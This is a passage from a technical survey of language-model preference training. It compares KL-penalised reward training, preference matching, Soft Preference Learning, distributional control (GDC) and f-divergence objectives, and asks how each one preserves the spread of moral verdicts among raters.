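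To see how lopsided reference models are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and computed each response's share of the pair's total probability under the reference model. The shares were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's split was much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a long response is nearly always far less probable than a short one.

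That measurement compares two particular strings, so it is weak evidence about verdicts. A one-line Yes may be a billion times as probable as a particular three-paragraph No while the model still answers No in 40% of samples, because a three-paragraph No can be worded in so many ways. So the experiment shows that the reference model strongly affects which response survives, but not that entire moral positions disappear for this reason.

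The reference model's influence is a bias if the raters' shares are the right standard. But a developer might see it as a safeguard if they distrust a few dozen contractors and want to preserve some of the views of the much larger population that wrote the training text.

### Matching the raters

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would remove the reference model's influence. They write the objective as the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function of the policy's own probability for the response, and ask which R makes the preference-matching policy optimal. At an optimum that keeps the probabilities summing to one, every response must satisfy

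r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

Under preference matching, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, which turns the condition into R + πR′ = −log π + constant. Differentiating once more gives

π R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

and the solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that have no effect on the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy. To match the raters, then, the developer drops the KL penalty and adds the policy's entropy to the reward with a weight of exactly 1. In the dilemma, with one response per verdict, the target becomes 55/45 whatever the base model said.

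However, the reference model had also kept the output in recognisable language. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B with the pure entropy term, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token, rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, and the text no longer read like human writing. For Llama-2-7B, the difference was smaller, 7.15 compared with 5.48. Their explanation is that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and that the reward model scores them unreliably. Suppose that every meaningless string earned 20 points less than a good answer. Each would be about two billionths as probable as a good answer, but there are some 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, so nonsense would still take up almost all the probability.

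They therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold and the usual KL penalty to the rest. In theory, this matches the reward model's preferences among the responses above the threshold. But they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any whole response is that probable, so the code presumably applies the threshold token by token, which the theorem doesn't cover.

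They trained both models on conversations from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and measured how far each trained model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses diverged from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under the KL penalty to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The abstract reports these as improvements of 29% and 41%. For Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the improvement was 13%.

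Even the improved divergence for Llama, 1.57, indicates a poor match with the reward model. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, a model would get the same score by always giving a response to which the reward model assigned a 21% probability. The outputs didn't become more varied either. In that run, entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under the KL penalty, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold made the model concentrate on responses the reference model already considered likely. The experiments support the claim that the method brings a policy closer to its reward model, but they offer no evidence that it brings back minority answers.

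### Separate weights for variety and for staying close

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken the link between its influence and the variety of the output. The KL penalty consists of two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The first part, the cross-entropy, measures how improbable the reference model finds the policy's responses. The second is the policy's entropy. Ordinary training gives both the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to let the reward count for more also lowers the incentive for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

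E[r] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

For two answers the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α = β recovers ordinary training. Raising α above β is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus η that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, with α = β + η. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version that trains directly on ranked pairs, as DPO does, and use it in their experiments.

At α = 1, the exponent on p is 1, so the target keeps the raters' shares without amplifying them, apart from a factor of π_ref^β. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as proportional representation, which holds exactly only if the reference model gives each answer equal probability or β is zero. The extra factor has little effect when β is small. The table gives the target share of Yes in the dilemma, starting from a base model that splits 60/40.

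| Training objective | 55% of raters prefer Yes | 80% of raters prefer Yes |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 65% | 86% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 92% | 99.9999% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 77% | 99.9% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 56% | 81% |
| Preference matching | 55% | 80% |

The optimal policy is also the DPO policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so the ratio α/β works as a temperature on whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution separately at each token. If that gave each token a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token response would contain at least one such token 87% of the time, and the model would then continue from it. A temperature on whole responses avoids this accumulation of errors and keeps all responses in the same order of probability.

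Raising the temperature can change which verdict is most likely. Suppose the DPO policy has one Yes response with probability 0.6 and four No responses with probability 0.1 each. At a temperature of 2 on whole responses, the Yes response is still the most likely single response, at 38%, but the four No responses now total 62%. If the first word decides the verdict, applying the same temperature to each token would instead leave Yes at 55%. Preference matching and MARA have the same problem because they also assign weight to each response separately.

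In the main experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and compared Soft Preference Learning, at whole-response temperatures from 1 to 11, with DPO at various token temperatures. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of variety and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off for all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. In six of the nine, it also beat three sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens. Its quality fell as the whole-response temperature rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense, whereas DPO's did at token temperatures not far above 1.

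In one test that comes close to moral questions, each model wrote 32 free-form responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social opinions. GPT-4o-mini rated every response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Soft Preference Learning at a temperature of 2 gave ratings about as widely spread as DPO's at a token temperature of 1.4, and both were more spread out than ordinary DPO's. Soft Preference Learning's text stayed coherent. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with those of any human population, so the test shows a wider range of opinions but doesn't show that their proportions matched any population's.

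More varied answers reduced accuracy in mathematics, except on hard problems with many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning at a temperature of 1.1 found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO with a raised token temperature. DPO did best on problems of medium difficulty. These tests used temperatures of only 1.1 and 1.2, and even at 1.2, the target probability of the majority view when raters split 80/20 is above 99.99%. A temperature that helps a model try different methods in mathematics may therefore barely raise the probability that it expresses a minority's moral view.

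Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers, MMLU and TruthfulQA. On such questions, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been before preference training. Raising the whole-response temperature reduced the error until the model was better calibrated than before that training, with about the same accuracy. The promotion dilemma has no agreed answer, so a 55/45 policy would be calibrated only in the different sense of matching the split among raters.

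### If the minority made a mistake

Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1, short of full proportionality, gave the best results. They suggest rater error as one possible reason. Citing earlier work, they report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random. Overweighting the majority then works like a majority vote, removing mistakes that a proportional model would reproduce.

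The argument is strong. If every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it independently with the same probability, a disagreement rate of 37% implies that each rater is right about 75% of the time. A proportional model would then give the worse response a quarter of the time, only because raters were tired or careless. With β = 0.1, the target gives the worse response in about one case in 75,000.

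On this assumption, the 92% in the dilemma also makes sense as a Bayesian's probability that Yes is correct. A Bayesian who started at 60% would reach 92% after ten independent raters, each right 55% of the time, had all chosen Yes. β = 0.01 would correspond to a hundred such raters.

But the same 37% would arise if no rater ever made a mistake and about 75% of them sincerely held one view and 25% the other. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 37% disagreement rate between annotators, as an example of how diverse human preferences are. We can't tell from the rate alone which reading is right. Asking the same raters again some weeks later would help, since careless answers would be more likely to change than convictions. So would checking whether each person's answers to related dilemmas are consistent.

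Slocum and colleagues raise a third possibility for word choice. A rater with no preference between two synonyms picks one at random, and the resulting even split is worth keeping, even though it is statistical noise. Something similar could happen when a rater finds a dilemma evenly balanced. Treating the choice as error would then remove the only evidence of that rater's indecision.

The case for sharpening therefore depends on the assumption that a moral question has one best answer, which raters perceive imperfectly, while the case for proportional shares depends on the assumption that the model should reproduce the division among raters. Each assumption probably holds for some comparisons in the same dataset. But β applies to all of them, so a developer can't set it low enough to correct careless judgements about grammar without also suppressing the minority position on abortion.

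### The average user

A separate line of work studies how well training serves people on average when they really do disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible response. Users choose between pairs of responses with some randomness, each following their own Bradley–Terry model, and a sharpness parameter s determines how reliably they pick the response they prefer. (The paper writes s as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) The distortion of a training method is a ratio, taken in the worst case over populations and reference models. It divides the highest average utility that any policy within a given KL distance of the reference model could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method finds.

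Some distortion is unavoidable because choices reveal little about the strength of a preference. Suppose that 82% of users slightly favour Yes, with a utility difference of 0.1, while 18% strongly favour No, with a difference of 1, and that even a user with the strongest possible preference picks the wrong response 1% of the time. Users then choose Yes in 50.4% of comparisons, although No has more than twice the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly s/2, which is 2.34 at this error rate. With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle look for patterns within each person's answers, but the bound still applies to a large class of ordinary methods.

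An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It fits no reward and looks for a policy that would win at least half its comparisons against any other policy within the permitted distance of the reference model. Ordinary reward training does worse, and under a KL constraint its distortion can grow exponentially with s.

The proof of that result uses three responses. Nearly everyone loves c and mildly likes a, while a tiny minority loves only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because the minority prefers it. If raters mostly see comparisons that involve c, the reward model scores b above a, even though almost everyone prefers a to b. This does no harm if the model can produce c, but if the reference model hardly ever does, the KL constraint leaves a choice between a and b, and the trained model produces b.

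The construction depends on raters seeing responses that the reference model seldom gives, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the responses raters see have the same distribution as the model's. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, answers that question for reward training with clipped rewards. In what it calls a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to s times B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, distortion is within a constant factor of the best achievable. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make reward training break down, and that the loss from a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

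This is a good defence of reward training in the standard pipeline, where raters compare responses that the reference model has just generated. It's weaker when developers train a model on comparisons of other models' responses, which is common, and developers who don't clip the rewards can't rely on it directly.

On moral questions, both papers treat disagreement as a difference in what people want to receive, with some noise in how each person reports it, and neither assumes that the minority is mistaken. But average utility doesn't reward variety, because the average utility of a mixture of answers is just the average of their separate utilities. Without a KL constraint, one answer therefore always does at least as well as any mixture. In the dilemma, where 55% of raters choose Yes, even Nash learning would answer Yes every time if there were no constraint. A model can therefore have the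 lowest possible distortion and still never give the answer that 45% of its raters preferred.

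## Setting the spread of answers directly: generation with distributional control

In reward training, the developer scores individual responses, and the spread of verdicts follows from the scores. To get a Yes half the time on the promotion dilemma, the developer has to find rewards that happen to produce that share. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method called generation with distributional control (GDC), which lets the developer specify the share directly. The developer states what the outputs should be like on average, and the model is trained towards whichever distribution meets that requirement and is closest to the base model.

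### The closest distribution with the right shares

Let a(x) be the probability that the base model gives to response x, and let φ(x) be a feature of the response, here 1 if it takes the Yes position and 0 if it doesn't. The average of φ over many samples is the share of Yes answers. The developer picks a value μ for that average, and the target p is the distribution that minimises

KL(p‖a), subject to Σ p(x) φ(x) = μ

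Like the KL penalty in reward training, this divergence averages over the new distribution and not over the base model. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and a second one, ν, to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

log [p(x)/a(x)] + 1 − λφ(x) − ν = 0

and therefore

p(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and λ takes whatever value brings the average of φ to μ. With several features, λφ(x) becomes a sum with one λ for each.

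Any other distribution c that meets the constraint is further from the base model, by an amount that Khalifa and colleagues take from information geometry:

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

The identity holds because log [p(x)/a(x)] equals λφ(x) − log Z, so its average depends only on the average of φ, which is the same under c and p. Since KL(c‖p) is positive unless c equals p, the target is unique.

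If μ is 1, every response must have the feature. No finite λ achieves this, but in the limit the target is the base model with all other responses removed, which is the filtered model of *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Khalifa and colleagues call this kind of requirement pointwise, and a requirement about a share of responses distributional. A program can check a pointwise constraint one response at a time, so φ could also serve as a reward. With a distributional constraint, whether another Yes brings the model closer to the required share depends on how often it already answers Yes.

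In the dilemma, the base model answers Yes 60% of the time and No 40%, and the developer wants 50/50. The weights must satisfy 0.6 exp(λ) = 0.4, so λ = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 and Z = 0.8. The probability of each Yes response falls by a sixth, and that of each No response rises by a quarter. If the base model was three times as likely to write "Yes, tell her" as "I think she deserves to know", the adjusted model is too.

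### The same shift as a reward for No

The target has the same form as the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, except that λφ(x) replaces r(x)/β. So an extra reward of 0.041 for No at β = 0.1 gives the same 50/50 split.

But that reward gives the intended share only when the base model starts at 60/40. If the base model answers Yes to a dilemma 90% of the time, the same reward would leave Yes at 86%, whereas constraining the share to one half would change λ to about −2.20. An error in the reward also matters far more than an error in the share, since a reward gap of 0.5 would leave Yes at only 1%. A learned reward model would also score some Yes answers above others and so change which of them remain likely, while φ gives them all the same value.

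Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes reward training with a KL penalty as a special case of distribution matching, which he considers strictly more general. For example, the filtered model satisfies a pointwise constraint exactly, but the KL-penalised optimum never does, because it leaves the unwanted responses some probability.

### Finding λ and training the policy

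With one yes-or-no feature, λ has a simple formula. With several overlapping features, Khalifa and colleagues estimate the λs from samples. They draw a large batch from the base model, give each response the weight exp(λφ(x)), and use the weighted average of φ to estimate its average under the target, a method called self-normalised importance sampling. Then they adjust λ by gradient descent until the estimate is close to μ, reusing the same batch for every value they try. For example, if a batch has 600 Yes and 400 No responses, λ = −0.41 gives each Yes a weight of two-thirds and each No a weight of 1, so both sides have a total weight of 400.

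The formula for p now gives the relative probability of any two responses, but it doesn't provide a way to write one token by token. For that, a policy π has to learn to imitate p. The training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ p(x) log π(x), which differs from the forward KL, KL(p‖π), only by a constant. With samples from p, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Without them, Khalifa and colleagues use the distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm they adapted from earlier work by Parshakova and others. It draws each response from a proposal distribution q, initially the base model, and corrects for the difference between q and the target by changing the size of the update:

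update to the parameters ∝ [a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / q(x)] · ∇ log π(x)

While q is the base model, a sampled Yes in the dilemma gets a weight of two-thirds and a sampled No gets a weight of 1. Each update makes the sampled response more probable, but the average update is zero when π equals p, so training does not push the policy past 50/50.

From time to time, the algorithm estimates whether π is closer to the target than q is, and if so, it replaces q with π and samples from that instead. This helps when the wanted responses are rare. Khalifa and colleagues tested it by requiring generated texts to contain a particular word. They used words that occurred in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of the base model's texts. Replacing q in this way made training converge faster in all three cases, and the advantage was larger for the rarer words.

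### The experiments of 2020

The researchers used GPT-2, a small model by current standards. They first ran 17 tests with pointwise constraints, such as including a given word or satisfying a sentiment classifier, because these tests let them compare GDC with three reward-maximisation methods. The first method maximised φ alone. The second maximised the unnormalised target probability a(x)φ(x). The third, by Ziegler and others, maximised φ with a KL penalty, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

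Maximising φ alone soon satisfied the constraint but moved the policy very far from GPT-2, and the texts degenerated into repeated words. The KL-penalised method reached a slightly higher reward than GDC, but its samples were less diverse and its training was less stable. GDC stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but after 30,000 steps some of its texts still failed the constraint.

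The alternatives to GDC produced little variety in a test that required very positive text. In 10,000 samples, the policy that maximised a(x)φ(x) wrote the same sentence every time, thanking readers for supporting journalism. The KL-penalised policy wrote that sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times. Repeating the single most probable sentence that meets the requirement maximises the first policy's objective. The KL-penalised objective, however, preserves GPT-2's proportions among equally rewarded texts. GDC's samples suggest that the very positive texts were varied, so the KL-penalised policy probably lost its variety during training rather than because of its objective.

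For the distributional tests, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies. The resulting model wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. They set a target of 50% women in one experiment and changed the shares of four professions in another.

| Share of biographies | Before | Target | After GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
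| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Four more experiments combined the two kinds of constraint by requiring all the biographies to be about one profession and half of them to be about women. Between 75% and 93% of the biographies had the right profession, and between 29% and 38% were about women.

All the shares moved in the right direction, but several ended well short of the target. Part of the gap for women may come from the first step, where the researchers stopped adjusting λ once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single constraint, that allows the share to be off by ten percentage points. If the search stopped as soon as it could, the target distribution had only about 40% women, and the policy came close to that. The tolerance is too small to explain the 20-point shortfall for science.

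Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-2 had trouble representing such targets. They generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. The version with the lowest loss on held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its texts, and further training raised that figure only by overfitting. A verdict in the first word of a response should be easier to control than a word that can come anywhere, but a verdict that comes after several paragraphs of reasoning might be just as hard to control.

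These results show that training can move shares by large amounts without the collapse seen under reward maximisation. The distributional tests didn't include a reward-based method, so they don't show whether GDC controls shares better than reward training does.

### What replaced the original algorithm

GDC's target has held up better than its training algorithm. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) repeated a gender-balance test and found that training with any of three other divergences fitted the target better than training with the original forward KL.

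*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) gives two algorithms for the same problem. CGM-reward also estimates the weights from base-model samples and then fits the target, but it uses reverse KL for the fit. CGM-relax does not estimate λ separately. It minimises the squared difference between the model's current average and the required one, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

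They tested both on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model, by having it write children's stories about people in various professions. Before training, only 18% of its stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer, and asking for equal probabilities in the prompt left much of the imbalance. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but its model ended up further from the base model. At the same distance, CGM-reward did slightly better than the older method.

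*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to GRPO. The method sorts each group of sampled responses into categories and compares each category's share with its target. In the simplest version, a response's reward is its category's target share minus its current share. If ten of 16 responses to the dilemma said Yes and the target was one half, each Yes would get −0.125 and each No +0.125. The reward for No shrinks as No becomes more common, reaches zero at 50/50 and turns negative beyond that, whereas a fixed reward would stay the same.

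They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, solved in five languages, and programming problems, solved in five programming languages. All runs began from a version that used the languages about equally. When only correct answers were rewarded, solutions became concentrated in Chinese on one mathematics dataset, in Spanish on the other and in Python on the programming problems. Adding the additional reward with a uniform target kept the shares closer to equal in every configuration. Across uniform and non-uniform targets, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone, partly because the model solves problems better in some languages than in others. This measure of accuracy doesn't apply to moral dilemmas, although a model might still argue one side less competently.

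### Applying it to moral verdicts

No published study appears to have used GDC or these successors to set the shares of moral verdicts. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, remarks that few papers try to match a model's outputs to a distribution of human values. His own experiment comes close. He took survey questions about politics, religion and culture, and trained a one-billion-parameter model directly on the shares of respondents who chose each option. Each answer is a single letter, which makes it possible to calculate the forward KL exactly, without importance sampling. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's shares and the respondents' fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Unlike GDC's, his training objective has no term that keeps the model near its starting point.

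*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tunes models on a real moral decision, using people's individual choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The training had no stated target for the share of each answer, but some of the models' choice frequencies moved towards the human ones.

To apply GDC to free-form answers, a developer needs a classifier to label each response's verdict, and the classifier's errors distort the shares. If it mistook a fifth of the No answers for Yes, perhaps because they open with sympathy for the colleague, it would count the base model's 60/40 split as 68% Yes. After training to a measured 50/50, the true share of Yes would be about 44%. The developer must also decide how to score refusals. Smith and colleagues scored stories with a male character −1, ambiguous ones 0 and those with a female character +1, and required an average of zero. A model that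 wrote only ambiguous stories would meet that constraint. Similarly, if refusals scored 0, a model that refused every dilemma would meet a constraint that verdicts average zero. The KL term discourages this solution when the base model seldom refuses, but a separate constraint on refusals would be safer.

The number of samples needed depends on how far the target is from the base model. When the target is 50/50 and the base model gives 60/40, a thousand weighted samples are as informative as about 960 unweighted ones. If the base model answered No only 1% of the time, each No would need 99 times the weight of a Yes, and the thousand samples would be worth about 40. If it answered No once in a thousand times, there would be a 37% chance that the batch contained no such answers, and then no value of λ could bring the estimate to one half. The group-based method has a similar weakness. When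 No falls to 2% of answers, 72% of groups of 16 contain none, so all the responses in those groups get the same reward and GRPO makes no correction. Kulkarni and colleagues saw a requested category fall below 2% in some runs. Preserving a spread is therefore easier than restoring it after reward training has removed it.

Khalifa and colleagues controlled one distribution, over biographies written without a prompt, whereas each moral dilemma has its own spread of answers. Constraining only the average over dilemmas would achieve little. If a model answers Yes 90% of the time on one dilemma and 30% on another, the closest model to it that averages 50% answers Yes 82% of the time on the first and 18% on the second. Korbak's thesis extends distribution matching to prompted models by giving each prompt its own target, and Smith and colleagues gave each profession its own constraint while training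 a single set of additional parameters. On six professions left out of training, the balance improved in four and got worse in two, so a developer could not assume that the right spread on the promotion dilemma would carry over to dilemmas with no target of their own.

### Who sets the shares

Someone has to choose μ, and the mathematics works equally well for any value between 0 and 1. In the gender experiments, Smith and colleagues asked for as many female lawyers as male ones, although they cite a 41% share of women among American attorneys in 2024. Either share could serve as the target, and for moral verdicts there are more possible targets.

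Equal shares depend on how the developer counts positions, so they are less neutral than they look. If the categories are Yes and No, Yes gets half the answers. If the developer splits Yes into telling the colleague at once and warning the friend first, each of the three categories gets a third, so Yes gets two-thirds in total.

A developer could set μ from a survey of people's moral judgements. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) computes a suitable figure, the share of people who judged the action acceptable in each of a set of dilemmas. Survey errors would have less effect under GDC than under reward training, because an error of ten percentage points in the survey moves the target by only ten points. The developer must still decide which population to survey, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes whose values to use as an important question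 that alignment work has left unaddressed. If the developer overrides some of the shares to keep out that population's prejudices, those targets again reflect the developer's own choice.

Another option is to ask people to agree on a target together. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview participants about the values that matter in a situation and combines their answers into a target they endorse. This target has a better claim to legitimacy than one a developer chooses alone. But an endorsed set of values doesn't specify how often the model should say Yes, and participants who agree that honesty matters most in the dilemma might reasonably want it to say Yes every time.

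The developer could also keep the base model's shares of each answer, which can require a constraint because other constraints may shift them. Suppose that every response must be polite, and that all the No answers in the 60/40 split are polite but only half of the Yes answers are. Removing the rude answers would cut Yes to 43%. A second constraint, holding Yes at 60%, would restore the split by doubling the relative weight of the polite Yes answers. This use of GDC comes closest to preventing an accidental loss of moral diversity, but it makes whatever mix of opinions the training text contained the standard.

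GDC makes the intended shares explicit, whichever source the developer uses for them. In reward training, the model's shares depend on the raters, the base model and β in ways that few developers calculate. The control GDC provides would also let a company favour its own side of a dispute. Someone who asks the question once gets one verdict and can't tell whether the company set Yes at 50% or 80%, so outsiders could check a published figure only by sampling the model many times.

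## Choosing how to measure the mismatch: f-divergence policy gradients and their successors

Once a developer has chosen a target distribution, say a 50/50 split on the promotion dilemma, they still need a way to measure how far the policy is from it. Khalifa and colleagues used forward KL, while reward training with a KL penalty uses reverse KL. Go and colleagues treated both as members of one family, the f-divergences, and built a training algorithm, f-DPG, that can minimise any of them. They wanted to know whether the choice matters in practice, when the model can't represent the target exactly or the optimiser doesn't reach it.

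### One gradient for the whole family

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio π(y)/p(y). The ratio is 1 when the policy gives a response exactly its target probability, and above 1 when the policy produces that response too often. A convex function f with f(1) = 0 converts each ratio into a number, and the divergence is the average of these numbers under the target:

D_f(π‖p) = E_p[f(π/p)] = Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y))

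If t is the ratio, f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = ½|1 − t| gives total variation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, comes from f(t) = t log[2t/(t+1)] + log[2/(t+1)].

Only π depends on the model's parameters, so p(y) cancels when we differentiate, and each term of the sum contributes f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

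∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π/p) ∇log π]

This average is over the policy's own samples, so training needs no samples from the target. Apart from the sign, the average is the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning with −f′(π/p) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call that quantity a pseudo-reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes with the policy. Adding a constant to it leaves the average update the same, so the table lists each pseudo-reward shifted to be zero when the policy matches the target.

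| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | No: target 40%, policy 1% | Yes: target 60%, policy 99% | A response 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | +3.69 | −0.50 | −4.61 |
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | +39 | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[(1 + p/π)/2] | +3.02 | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | +½ if π < p, −½ if π > p | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four divergences reward the underrepresented No and penalise the overrepresented Yes. Forward KL gives each No by far the largest reward. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, its average push towards No is about nine times that of reverse KL. However, nearly all of that push comes from the one sample in a hundred that answers No. In batches of 16 samples, 85% lack a No, and in the rest a single response dominates the update.

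The last column describes a response that the target almost rules out, such as a garbled one. Under reverse KL, the penalty grows without limit as the target probability falls, which can drive the policy away from whole regions of text. The other three penalties are bounded, at −1 for forward KL, −0.69 for Jensen–Shannon and −0.5 for total variation. Unlike reverse KL, these three can therefore use the filtered model directly as the target.

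Developers usually know the target only up to the constant Z. An error in Z merely rescales the updates under forward KL and adds a constant to the pseudo-reward under reverse KL. The error matters more under the other two divergences, because Z determines whether a response counts as too rare or too common. f-DPG estimates Z from the policy's samples and averages the estimates over training. Go and colleagues found that these averages converged to the true value.

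### What the experiments of 2023 found

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The models are tiny by today's standards, but the design is still useful because it holds the target fixed and varies only the divergence.

In one task, GPT-2 had to write positive text. The reward was log φ, where φ is a classifier's probability that the text was positive, and β was 0.1. The target was therefore proportional to GPT-2's probability times φ¹⁰, the same sharpening that β = 0.1 applies to a majority of raters. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. Its output also had low entropy. Each of the other objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

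When the target required a particular word, forward KL did worst, even when the researchers scored the results by forward KL. The rarest of the four words, "Wikileaks", appeared in about eight in a million of GPT-2's texts. If the target is the filtered model, the first text in training that contains the word has a pseudo-reward of about 125,000 under forward KL, compared with about 11 under Jensen–Shannon. Go and colleagues attribute the poor result to the noise from such large, rare rewards. A larger batch reduced the noise, but forward KL still performed worse.

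Two tasks set a target for an average over many texts, as a developer would for moral verdicts. One required every biography to contain a science word and half of them to have more female than male pronouns. Reverse KL gave the best results here, although apparently with some loss of entropy, so it can work well when the target specifies a split. In the other task, on religious prejudice, a classifier scored how favourably GPT-2 wrote about Muslims, and the target was the average score of its texts about Christians. Training raised the score for Muslims from 68% of that level to 80% on average. Total variation had trouble in this task because its pseudo-reward stays at plus or minus one half even when the policy is close to the target, so the updates remain noisy.

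Across the experiments, reverse KL usually gave high scores on the desired feature but little diversity, while forward KL gave low scores and high diversity. No other divergence beat Jensen–Shannon on both measures. The pseudo-rewards in the table may explain this. Jensen–Shannon's pseudo-reward for a missing answer grows only with the logarithm of the shortfall, so rare samples don't dominate the update. Its penalty for an excess is bounded, so the policy is pushed less strongly away from parts of the target. Go and colleagues consider this explanation plausible and recommend Jensen–Shannon as a reasonable default.

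They also repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The scores improved with size, but the ranking of the divergences stayed much the same. They expected this to continue in larger models, but these experiments can't establish that.

Another test used a target that the policy could represent exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at the start of training, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target. A developer who stopped training early because the scores looked good would have kept the narrow model.

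### A different penalty gives a different target

Go and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, instead changed the penalty that holds the policy near the reference model, and this moves the target itself. Their objective is

E[r(y)] − β D_f(π‖π_ref)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so for every response

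r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

This equation holds when f′ is undefined at zero, which ensures that the optimum gives every response some probability. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon qualify, but total variation doesn't. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels and a developer can train on ranked pairs as in DPO. Wang and colleagues call the method f-DPO.

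For the dilemma, suppose again that the reference model splits 60/40 and that 55% of raters prefer Yes. The equation then gives these shares for No:

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 8% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Forward KL | 15% | 1.9% |

Jensen–Shannon does worst here, partly because of its scale. For small departures from the reference model, it is half as strong as the other two at the same β, and doubling β to compensate would raise No from 4% to 11%. But at small β, the minority answer's share of its target still shrinks exponentially, as it does with reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon's good results in f-DPG are therefore weak evidence that it works well as a penalty. Only the forward-KL penalty leaves No an appreciable share at β = 0.01, and GX-Chen and colleagues showed that even this penalty does not guarantee coverage.

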